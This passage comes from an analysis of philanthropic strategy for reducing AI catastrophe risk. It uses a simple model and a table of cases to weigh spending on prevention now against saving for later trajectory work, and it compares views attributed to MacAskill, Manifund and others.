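0.2e^(−x) × (value of the future) = (chance of survival) × 0.1R × e^(−0.5Ry)

The left side is the increase in the chance of survival from spending more on prevention, multiplied by the value of survival. The right side is the increase in value from saving more, multiplied by the chance that anyone survives to enjoy it. When R is 1, the two sides are equal if 48 percent of the budget is spent early.

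The next table gives the best early share in six cases. It also gives the expected value, multiplied by 100, at that share, at 5 percent (as in MacAskill's draft), and at 40 percent (the middle of Manifund's range).

| Case | Best early share | Value at best share | Value at 5% | Value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 48% | 47.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| R = 3 | 32% | 53.7 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| R = 10 | 52% | 60.1 | 56.5 | 59.8 |
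| R = 100 | 90% | 64.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| R = 3, later work delivers half the gain | 53% | 48.6 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| R = 3, initial risk of 50% | 70% | 43.0 | 34.2 | 41.1 |

A higher return at first favours saving, because each saved dollar does more. But when R is 10, saving about half of the budget is enough to achieve nearly everything later work can, and when R is 100, saving a tenth is enough. Very high returns can therefore be a reason to spend more now. Saving most of the budget then makes sense only if there will be an enormous amount of useful work left to pay for.

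R also differs from the investment return because it includes changes in how much good each dollar does. If a donor's money grows thirtyfold but each dollar does only a tenth as much good, because other donors have taken the best opportunities, R is 3. In Manifund's example, a donor who waits goes from providing half of the funding to providing 1 percent, so R would be about 0.02. In the model, spending the whole budget now is best whenever R is below about 0.4.

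The fifth case allows for value lock-in. If lock-in has an even chance of coming before the saved money can have any effect, later work delivers half the gain on average, and the best early share rises from 32 to 53 percent. Uncertainty about R has a similar effect. If R is equally likely to be 0 or 6, it still averages 3, but the best early share is 54 percent, because the gain from a very high return is smaller than the loss from no return.

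In the last case, the risk starts at 50 percent instead of 20. The same early spending then removes two and a half times as much risk, and saved money is more likely to be wasted. This is probably the best explanation of Mowshowitz's confidence, since someone who expects a catastrophe by default will conclude that a large share of the budget should be spent early at almost any return.

An early share of 40 percent comes close to the best result in four of the six cases and is better than 5 percent in all of them. This supports Manifund's position only if prevention is easy to buy. If spending the entire budget now could reduce the risk by only about a tenth, the best early share with an R of 3 would be zero. MacAskill's estimate that good opportunities today amount to hundreds of millions a year is roughly a claim about how much prevention money can buy now, and it affects the best split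 more than whether investments return 10 times or 100 times.

When R is 3, any early share between 10 and 50 percent gives a result within about 1 percent of the best. So funders don't need to know the right share precisely, as long as they avoid extreme shares when those would give much worse results.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only early prevention and late trajectory work. MacAskill also wants to fund prevention during the intelligence explosion, for example by paying AI systems to study how other AI systems work. If much of the danger comes late enough for that research to help, saving is more valuable than the table suggests. The model also omits early trajectory work, such as getting an expiry clause into a treaty, and including it would make saving less valuable.

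The model also assumes that the only lasting effect of early spending is a lower risk, but such spending can also build organisations that later donors will need. If spending a tenth of the budget now doubled what the remaining money could achieve, it would be worth doing even if it prevented nothing. MacAskill and Manifund agree about this but disagree about how many of today's grants have that effect.

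The date of AI's arrival is also unknown. A foundation that saves until 2030 may find that AI has already arrived, or it may wait until 2045 for an intelligence explosion that its founders expected within three years. Because Ord's range of dates is broad, the foundation has reason to decide in advance what would make it start spending its savings, and to spend some money every year in case it misses the signal. An advantage of AI shares is that they would probably rise most if AI came quickly, when the foundation would need the money soonest. But they could also crash, or the foundation could be unable to sell them in time.

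The model divides the combined budget of all funders. A small donor barely changes that total and so has no reason to copy the ideal split. If large donors are saving too much, a small donor should give everything now, and if large donors are spending too much, the small donor should save. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A donor with $20 billion could fund hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of good opportunities and still have most of the money left, but a donor with $20,000 won't run out of opportunities.
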